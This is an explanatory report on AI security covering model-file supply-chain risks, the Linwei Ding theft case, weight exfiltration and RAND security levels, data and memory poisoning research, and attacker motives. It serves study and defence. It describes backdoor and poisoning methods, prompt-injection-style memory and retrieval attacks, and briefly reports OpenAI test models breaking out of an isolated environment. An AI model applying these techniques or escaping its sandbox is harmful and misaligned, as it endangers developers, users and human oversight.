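A firm can reduce this risk by fixing the exact version of each package it uses and recording the file's hash. Its computers then reject a changed file and don't install a new release until someone approves it. The firm has to check for security fixes itself, because those no longer arrive automatically. For its stricter security levels, RAND recommends reviewing every application before it is allowed to run on a device with sensitive access. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they have so many dependencies.

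### Model files that run code

In some formats, a downloaded model file can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch and other machine-learning tools have long used for saving models, stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. A step can call a function that the file's author chooses. If that function runs system commands, they run while the developer is loading the file.

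In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code when loaded. One opened a connection that let its author control the victim's computer. Some of the uploads may have been researchers' experiments rather than attacks. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed because they were compressed in an unusual way. Hugging Face removed them within a day, and the scanner's developers fixed the flaw.

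A file in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, contains only the model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them, so the loading program has no code to execute. Recent versions of PyTorch also block arbitrary functions in pickle files by default. Neither measure protects a user who agrees to run a separate script supplied with the model, and a file in a safe format can still contain backdoored weights.

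A publisher can sign a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since. Like the hashes that dataset publishers can issue, a signature doesn't reveal tampering that happened before it was created. The altered LiteLLM versions came through the project's real account, so a signature that the account produced automatically would also have looked genuine.

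Developers can also load unfamiliar files on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection. If any connection remains, the isolation depends on how secure that connection is. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had cut its test environment off from everything except the package program, and the models broke through that program.

### The Linwei Ding case

Insiders can steal files using access they already have. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, had permission to see confidential designs for the company's AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. According to the indictment, he first pasted the material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, less than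 two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

He took secrets about Google's AI infrastructure rather than model weights. The files covered its AI chips, a networking card and the software that coordinates thousands of chips in one supercomputer. Published counts of the material vary. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives a figure of more than 500 files from the trial, while NDTV Profit reports that a 2025 indictment listed more than 1,000 and that prosecutors showed the jury evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

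Ding founded a company in China in 2023 while he was still working for Google. One of the new company's documents mentioned Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found too little evidence that, when Ding took the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year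 in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". His August ruling had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the August description is fair, it reflects badly on Google's monitoring, since Ding kept uploading for nearly a year.

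### Getting a terabyte out

The weights of a leading model are much larger than Ding's documents, so they take longer to move. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. An intruder with a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second could move it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Now suppose the developer limits everything that leaves the weight store to 100 megabytes (MB) an hour. The same file would take 10,000 hours, or 417 days, so security staff would have more than a year to notice a transfer running constantly at the limit. RAND suggests a much tighter limit of 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour, or about 890 bits a second, for one kind of server, on which authorised researchers can run any code they like on the weights. A person can't read more than about 100 bits a second, so researchers who only need to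 read their results would hardly notice the limit.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 MB an hour | At 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 417 days | 285 years |
| The whole model, half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 208 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the half-byte version | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 52 days | 36 years |

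The lower rows show the effect of compression. Developers often store parameters less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, and versions that use four bits per parameter still work reasonably well. A thief can compress the model in the same way before sending the file. RAND also warns that part of a model may be dangerous without the rest, particularly in designs that divide the work among many specialised sections. It advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the stored size. Under the 100 MB limit, sending a tenth of this model would take 42 days.

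A patient intruder could wait long enough to steal the whole file. RAND says most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a limit that delays theft by 417 days is useful only if someone is also watching the traffic.

Small leaks from several accounts can also add up to a large one. RAND gives a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte (GB) per researcher and a maximum of 50 accounts as examples. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of this model, far above the total of 1 per cent a year that RAND suggests in the same passage. A developer therefore has to set the combined limit first and work out the individual allowances from it.

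Answers to customers are a harder problem. A service that sends out 10 million answers a day, each 2 KB long, sends 20 GB, over eight times what the 100 MB limit would allow. The developer has to exempt this traffic or raise the limit, and an intruder could then try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would do little to stop theft and severely harm legitimate use.

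A thief could bypass the limited connection by copying the weights onto a memory card, since one the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. RAND therefore recommends sealing USB ports and keeping phones out of the rooms where developers store weights. Some insiders also have permission to make full copies, for instance to set up a new data centre. RAND would restrict that permission to 20 people and require several of them, including a senior executive, to approve each copy.

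Limits designed for weights barely protect documents. If 2,000 pages of plain text take up about 6 MB, they would pass through the limit of 100 MB an hour in under four minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the methods behind a model can also leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. A thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the methods, but one who lacks these can sell the methods to a company that has them.

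A limit on the developer's systems also doesn't cover copies that other organisations hold, such as customers that run the model on their own hardware. RAND's stricter levels don't allow any outside party to have the weights, so a developer that met them couldn't supply the model to such customers.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

How much security a developer needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money available to them for one operation, and matches each class with a security level (SL). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

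| Attackers | An operation is comparable to | Budget up to | Level | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | SL1 | Standard commercial security products and basic staff training |
| Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, encrypted; outside security tests |
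| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, or one employee with access | $1 million | SL3 | A few centrally managed copies that staff can't read directly |
| Leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists for a year, with a state's help | $10 million | SL4 | Output limits built into the hardware; a security team of about 100 |
| The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, for years | $1 billion | SL5 | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for use in products |

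SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four and SL5 eight. A state may hold many zero-days at once, so a defender has to assume that some layers will fail.

RAND's experts agreed strongly on confidential computing as a measure for SL4. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server could copy the weights only in encrypted form. In 2024 the technology was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips, and existing versions didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chips.

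The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 wasn't achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND also scored how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each route, but each score applies to a single operation. An attack with a one-in-ten chance of success is more likely than not to work at least once in seven independent attempts. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, though not all against the same company.

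AI models may make the classes out of date, because RAND defines them largely by human labour. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites unnamed people who said a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, an engineer at Tolmo, a company that sells AI security agents, says its agents already get similar results without the latest models, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. If he is right, one person with a modest budget may soon be able to mount an operation that RAND assigned to a team of ten.

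#### What developers say they have reached

Outsiders can't easily tell where a developer stands on this scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a researcher says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which SL2 already forbids. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

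Companies' own statements don't correspond exactly to RAND's levels. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted a security standard called ASL-3 for its model Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, so it is narrower than SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels only as recommended targets for more dangerous models, not as levels the company claims to have met. Neither company has published an independent audit that places it at a particular RAND level.

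### What has been taken so far

The best-known leak of model weights did not involve a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a file-sharing download, and Meta could not recall them.

In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. Output limits at Mistral could not have prevented the leak, because the file was already on the customer's computers. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and Mistral.

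In two reported cases, outside intruders obtained something other than a model's weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that held its models. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim that someone had gained access through a supplier's systems. Such access would give the group the model's answers but not its weights, and Anthropic could end it by closing that route.

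By late 2026 no developer or government had publicly confirmed that outside intruders had stolen the weights of a leading commercial model. This is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen them than that states haven't. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights, publish them or demand a ransom, and any of these could reveal the theft. An intelligence service could run the model on its own computers and keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

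## Poisoning the data a model learns from

An attacker who can't get into a developer's systems can still influence a model by changing what it learns from.

### Ways in

Pre-training data is the easiest to reach because so much of it comes from the open web. Fine-tuning sets are usually private, so an attacker has to become a contributor or deceive one. If a product keeps learning from its users' ratings or conversations, anyone with an account can try to poison that data.

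An attacker can also poison what the model reads while it works, without changing its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model. Some assistants also have a memory, which stores notes from past conversations for use in later ones. Unlike poisoned training data, text planted in these documents or notes takes effect without any training, as soon as the model reads it. It is also easier to remove, because the owner only has to find and delete it.

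Poisoned data can make a model worse overall, teach it a falsehood or plant a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's overall quality falls as the poisoned share of its data rises. A developer would probably notice a large fall. A single falsehood can be as hard to notice as a backdoor, because the rest of the model's behaviour may not change. Providers who alter their answers to hinder distillation are also poisoning data, because copiers train their own models on those answers.

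### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Researchers studying poisoning used to assume that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get anything into that data.

Attackers can buy expired domains that appear in datasets made up of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with their captions. When the owner of a domain stops renewing it, anyone can take it over and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

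Far fewer images are enough to do harm. In a test on their own computers, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts. In a similar test, the attack made an image safety filter flag a harmless picture more than 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the missing images, without serving any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads of datasets that they could have poisoned. They then checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already tried this. The only domain that showed those signs belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

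Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method, because its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers use snapshots of the site rather than the live pages. Wikipedia makes these snapshots twice a month, copying the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within half an hour when a particular article will be copied, and edit it just beforehand. The snapshot keeps the false version even if an editor soon corrects the live page.

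Carlini and colleagues calculated from 18 months of past edits that this attack could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. Most of the 35 other language editions they studied were more exposed than the English one, which matters because developers of models for those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

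Six of the image datasets now publish hashes, and the most popular download program can check them. The check catches every substituted image, but it also rejects images that have only been resized. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Requiring a match would discard 1.8 million images that were still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot by a day to include trusted editors' corrections.

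### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers had usually expressed the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion, and the number would grow with the size of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

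They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers measured how garbled the output was using perplexity, which is low for predictable text and very high for random tokens. They gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents to continue, with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably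 garbled.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The same models wrote normally without the trigger, so the poison hadn't simply made them worse overall.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000. The fraction for the largest model is:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

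The same documents make up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. That share is about 22 times larger, yet the effect is similar. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples. It may also be because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so more clean text does little to teach the model a different response to it.

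Two further experiments found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

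Applying the pre-training result to a commercial model requires a large extrapolation. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Gibberish is also a nuisance rather than a danger, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. The fine-tuning experiment did produce a harmful behaviour, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually keep private. Souly and colleagues didn't go on to train their pre-trained models as assistants, so they couldn't say whether the backdoor would survive that training.

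### What survives cleaning and later training

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces poisoned text from the web page to the finished model. The hypothetical attacker uses software to post comments on many websites, without knowing which pages a developer will collect for training.

Researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages. About 72 per cent of the poisoned comments survived when a program extracted the text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three figures suggests that about 0.13 per cent of pages could carry a poisoned comment into training data.

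At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which more than 6,000 would have comments, to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need over 30 times as many comments.

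The researchers next trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model preferred the attacker's choice. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size. The token counts follow from the paper's figure of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Increase after pre-training | Increase after clean fine-tuning |
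|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before fine-tuning, models trained on similar amounts of poisoned data showed similar shifts in the opinions they expressed, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. This fits Souly and colleagues' result and extends the pattern from backdoors to opinions. After fine-tuning, most of the effect was gone, especially in the larger model.

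In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor that survived further training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. An attacker could change that program at any time without touching the model again.

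One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's ordinary request. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Success with the folder path | Success with the rare string |
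|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Because these figures cover 32 attempts, they overstate the risk in a single session. If every request were equally vulnerable, 92.7 per cent would correspond to about an 8 per cent chance per attempt. But an agent that many employees use all day would provide many attempts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

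This attack also needed 100 million tokens of poison (0.1 per cent of 100 billion), more than 200 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents and used the rare string, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests, though this result comes from a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but not to make it reliably produce a harmful action that survives later training.

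The 2026 studies disagree about the effect of model size. Larger models kept less of the poison in one study and more in the other. The form of the poison may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that described the malicious command as a normal part of how a system works. When they used sample conversations instead, success with the folder path fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. Later training on clean conversations may overwrite behaviour the model learned from conversations, but not something it learned as a fact. The models trained in both studies were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

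### False medical facts

False information in training data can take effect without a trigger, so it can harm anyone who asks about the subject. For *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in a widely used training dataset. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

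In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with misinformation about vaccines. Harmful answers rose by 4.8 per cent. The attack took about 2,000 false articles, which a language model wrote for about $5. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would not have detected the poisoning.

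The increase is modest, and the models were much smaller than those most patients are likely to consult. The researchers estimated that poisoning a 70-billion-parameter model would take 40,000 articles, assuming the false articles must make up the same share of the training data. If the number of documents matters more than the share, fewer could be enough. But the web contains many true statements about vaccines that would compete with the false ones, whereas a rare trigger has no competing data.

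### Poisoned documents and memories

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested the same kind of attack on retrieval. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds documents to the collection that the application searches. Each document must resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it, and must also make the model give the false answer. With five documents per question, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time in a collection of millions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) described an attack that needed only one document per question.

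A large collection gives little protection because the model never receives most of it. If the application passes on the five closest matches and the attacker wrote all five, the model receives nothing else on the subject. The attacker does need a way to add documents, which is easy if the application searches the web but harder if it searches a company's reviewed manuals. The attacker also has to guess roughly what people will ask.

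Any user may be able to poison an AI agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents that save records of past tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up. The attacker asks a series of harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to save misleading records. When another user asks something similar, the agent finds those records and follows them. In a medical system, for example, the agent might look up the wrong patient.

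MINJA's developers claimed that the agents stored the malicious records more than 95 per cent of the time and the attack succeeded against later users more than 70 per cent of the time on most of the test sets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that these tests mostly used idealised conditions. An agent in daily use would already have many genuine records on common tasks, which would probably crowd out some of the planted ones. MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory, so keeping a separate memory for each customer would stop one customer from misleading another this way. A later attack, *InjecMEM* (2026), needs only one conversation.

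### Cases outside the laboratory

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in March 2016, was an early example of users corrupting a product that learns from them. It learned partly from its conversations on Twitter, and within a day users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned.

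In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, created PoisonGPT as a demonstration. The company altered an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise answered much as before, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's. Mithril was developing a product for proving where a model came from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

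Mithril edited the weights directly rather than poisoning training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar experiment, in which researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights, while its performance on other medical tasks stayed about the same. A malware scanner can't detect this kind of tampering because, unlike model files that run malicious code, the edited model contains no malware.

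Some people poison data to protect their own work. Nightshade, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to an artist's pictures before the artist posts them. A person still sees a cow in a field, but a model trained on the picture may learn to associate the word "cow" with something more like a handbag. Nightshade's developers want to make it expensive to train on art without permission. In their tests, fewer than 100 altered images could make an image generator produce the wrong pictures for one word. No major developer has publicly reported such damage, and in 2025 other researchers presented a tool that could detect nearly all Nightshade images and undo much of the alteration.

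Ordinary businesses looking for customers have tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding more than 50 different attempts by 31 companies over 60 days. The companies had put buttons on their websites that offered to summarise the page with an AI assistant, and the button's link also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figure doesn't show how often an assistant stored the instruction or later recommended the company.

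### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim of real-world poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, according to eWeek, that spread pro-Kremlin stories. NewsGuard, which rates news sources and sells its data to AI developers, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. They concluded that the network was trying to get its stories into the material that chatbots retrieve, a practice now called "LLM grooming".

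Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much lower rates in their own test of four chatbots. About 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable. These references tended to appear where few reputable outlets had covered the subject. The researchers therefore blamed gaps in the available sources, or "data voids", rather than manipulation.

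The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about claims it knew the network had spread, and worded some of its questions as if the claims were true. This method can show whether a chatbot can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues' test was small too, and covered only a few subjects.

NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gave a failure rate of 24 per cent on Pravda claims in May 2025, but this included questions that the chatbots didn't answer. They therefore repeated a claim at most 24 per cent of the time, down from 33 per cent in March.

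In September, Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that the rate of false answers about the news in general had doubled in a year. The Decoder reports that the rate rose from 18 to 35 per cent while refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. Among the questions chatbots answered, the false share rose much less, from 26 to 35 per cent. Axios linked the change to chatbots answering more questions and searching the web. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did "surprisingly well". Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries NPR had sent it.

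None of these tests separates what a model learned in training from what it found in a search. The links to Pravda sites suggest that search caused at least some of the failures. That would make the network a case of poisoned retrieval. There is no good public evidence that the network has changed any model's weights.

The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes many articles on obscure subjects will fill gaps that reputable outlets leave, and may be doing so on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues' data support the claim that gaps matter, but can't rule out that someone is exploiting them. Lawfare describes another Russian operation, Storm-1516, whose phrases spread so widely through fringe outlets that AI systems repeated them. Under either explanation, a chatbot would do better to favour established sources and tell users when it can't find any.

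### What the defences have caught

Provenance checks, which establish where data came from and whether it has changed, work well within narrow limits. A hash helps only if the publisher recorded it before anyone tampered with the file. COYO-700M, an image dataset, took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. If an attacker had already replaced those images, a hash made that day would have matched the replacements. Against poisoned comments, Graf and colleagues suggest removing all comments before training or treating pages with open comment forms as riskier, though they didn't test how much useful text would be lost.

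Filters remove a lot of poison by accident, because they reject poor text whether or not it is part of an attack. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the filters rejected 94.5 per cent of the pages with poisoned comments and 92.8 per cent of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, so it might stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

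Even a good filter may only force an attacker to plant more documents. If a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to plant 25,000. Doing that by hand would take a lot of work, but a program could do it easily.

Detecting a backdoor in a finished model is harder because the defender doesn't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, against 58.3 for the clean one, so test scores did not reveal the backdoor. Looking inside the model is more promising. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of models they had backdoored themselves, and the classifiers almost perfectly detected when a model was about to misbehave. But the researchers knew what kind of behaviour to expect. In February 2026 Microsoft described a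 scanner that searches a model for signs of a trigger. It needs the model's weights and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. *RevPRAG* (2024) similarly uses a model's internal activity to tell whether its answer came from a poisoned retrieved document.

Further training on clean data has had mixed results. It slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and it removed most of the preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted. It had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor, which succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 per cent after the last. Retraining from scratch would remove that backdoor, but only if the developer could first identify the poisoned documents.

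Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Requiring the agent to ask a person before it downloads and runs a program would expose their backdoor, whatever the trigger was. This resembles the advice on prompt injection and has the same weakness, which is that people may approve requests without reading them.

Checking a model's actions doesn't help when the harm is a false statement. Alber and colleagues compared a model's medical statements with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. This caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages, though about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. A hospital could have a clinician review the flagged passages, but this kind of check is only possible in fields where someone has already compiled and verified the facts.

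## Who attacks AI services, and why

Attackers' motives affect which methods they choose. Someone reselling stolen access to an AI service needs an API key that works now, while an intelligence service can wait years for a chance to copy a model's weights.

### The attackers compared

The table generalises from documented cases. There are many of these for rival developers and resellers but very few for protesters.

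| Attacker | Main aim | Resources | Patience | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | A better model for less money | Large: engineers, chips, thousands of accounts | Weeks or months | Distillation through proxy networks |
| Criminal resellers | Income from access that someone else pays for | Small: mostly free software | Until the key stops working | Stolen keys, fake accounts, open servers |
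| Resellers' customers | Cheap, anonymous or forbidden use | The price of the service | Very little | Buying from a reseller |
| Extortion gangs | A ransom | Moderate | Weeks | Breaking in and copying files |
| State intelligence services | Secrets, and help with spying | Very large | Years | Intrusion, and accounts under false names |
| Propagandists | Getting their claims into chatbots' answers | Moderate: networks of websites | Months or years | Publishing text that models will find |
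| Insiders | Money or a new career | Small, but they already have access | Months | Copying files they are allowed to open |
| Protesters | Deterring or embarrassing a company | Small | Varies | Altered images, stolen keys |
| Researchers | A publication, and often a fix | Skill and time | Months | Tests on their own accounts or with permission |

The best-funded attackers don't always use the most difficult method. A large developer could pay for a serious break-in, but the distillation campaigns that American companies have reported all went through those companies' APIs. The February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report from Google's threat intelligence group, explains that thieves don't need to break into a company's network if they can try to copy its model by asking it questions.

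Attackers in a hurry are easier to catch. A rival developer wants answers from the newest model before it goes out of date, so it sends many requests quickly. An intelligence service with no product to launch can copy files slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic.

Different attackers also use the same tools and suppliers. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. The group used publicly available software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, much as a commercial reseller would. TeamPCP, a criminal group that claimed responsibility for the LiteLLM compromise, sells the AI credentials it steals to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. A provider that finds pooled accounts therefore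 can't assume they belong to a reseller, but closing them will disrupt whoever is using them.

Some people belong in more than one row. Linwei Ding was an insider at Google who was also starting his own company. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who used stolen API keys in attacks on several victims. Google says it caught researchers as well as private companies trying to extract Gemini's abilities. Researchers' queries may look just like a rival's, so they have good reason to ask permission first, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI.

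Extortion gangs can demand money for a stolen model even if they can't run it. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes attackers who took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to release them unless it paid. Other attackers took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. The ransom depends on what secrecy is worth to the victim, so a small firm with a specialised model may be a target even if no other developer wants the model.

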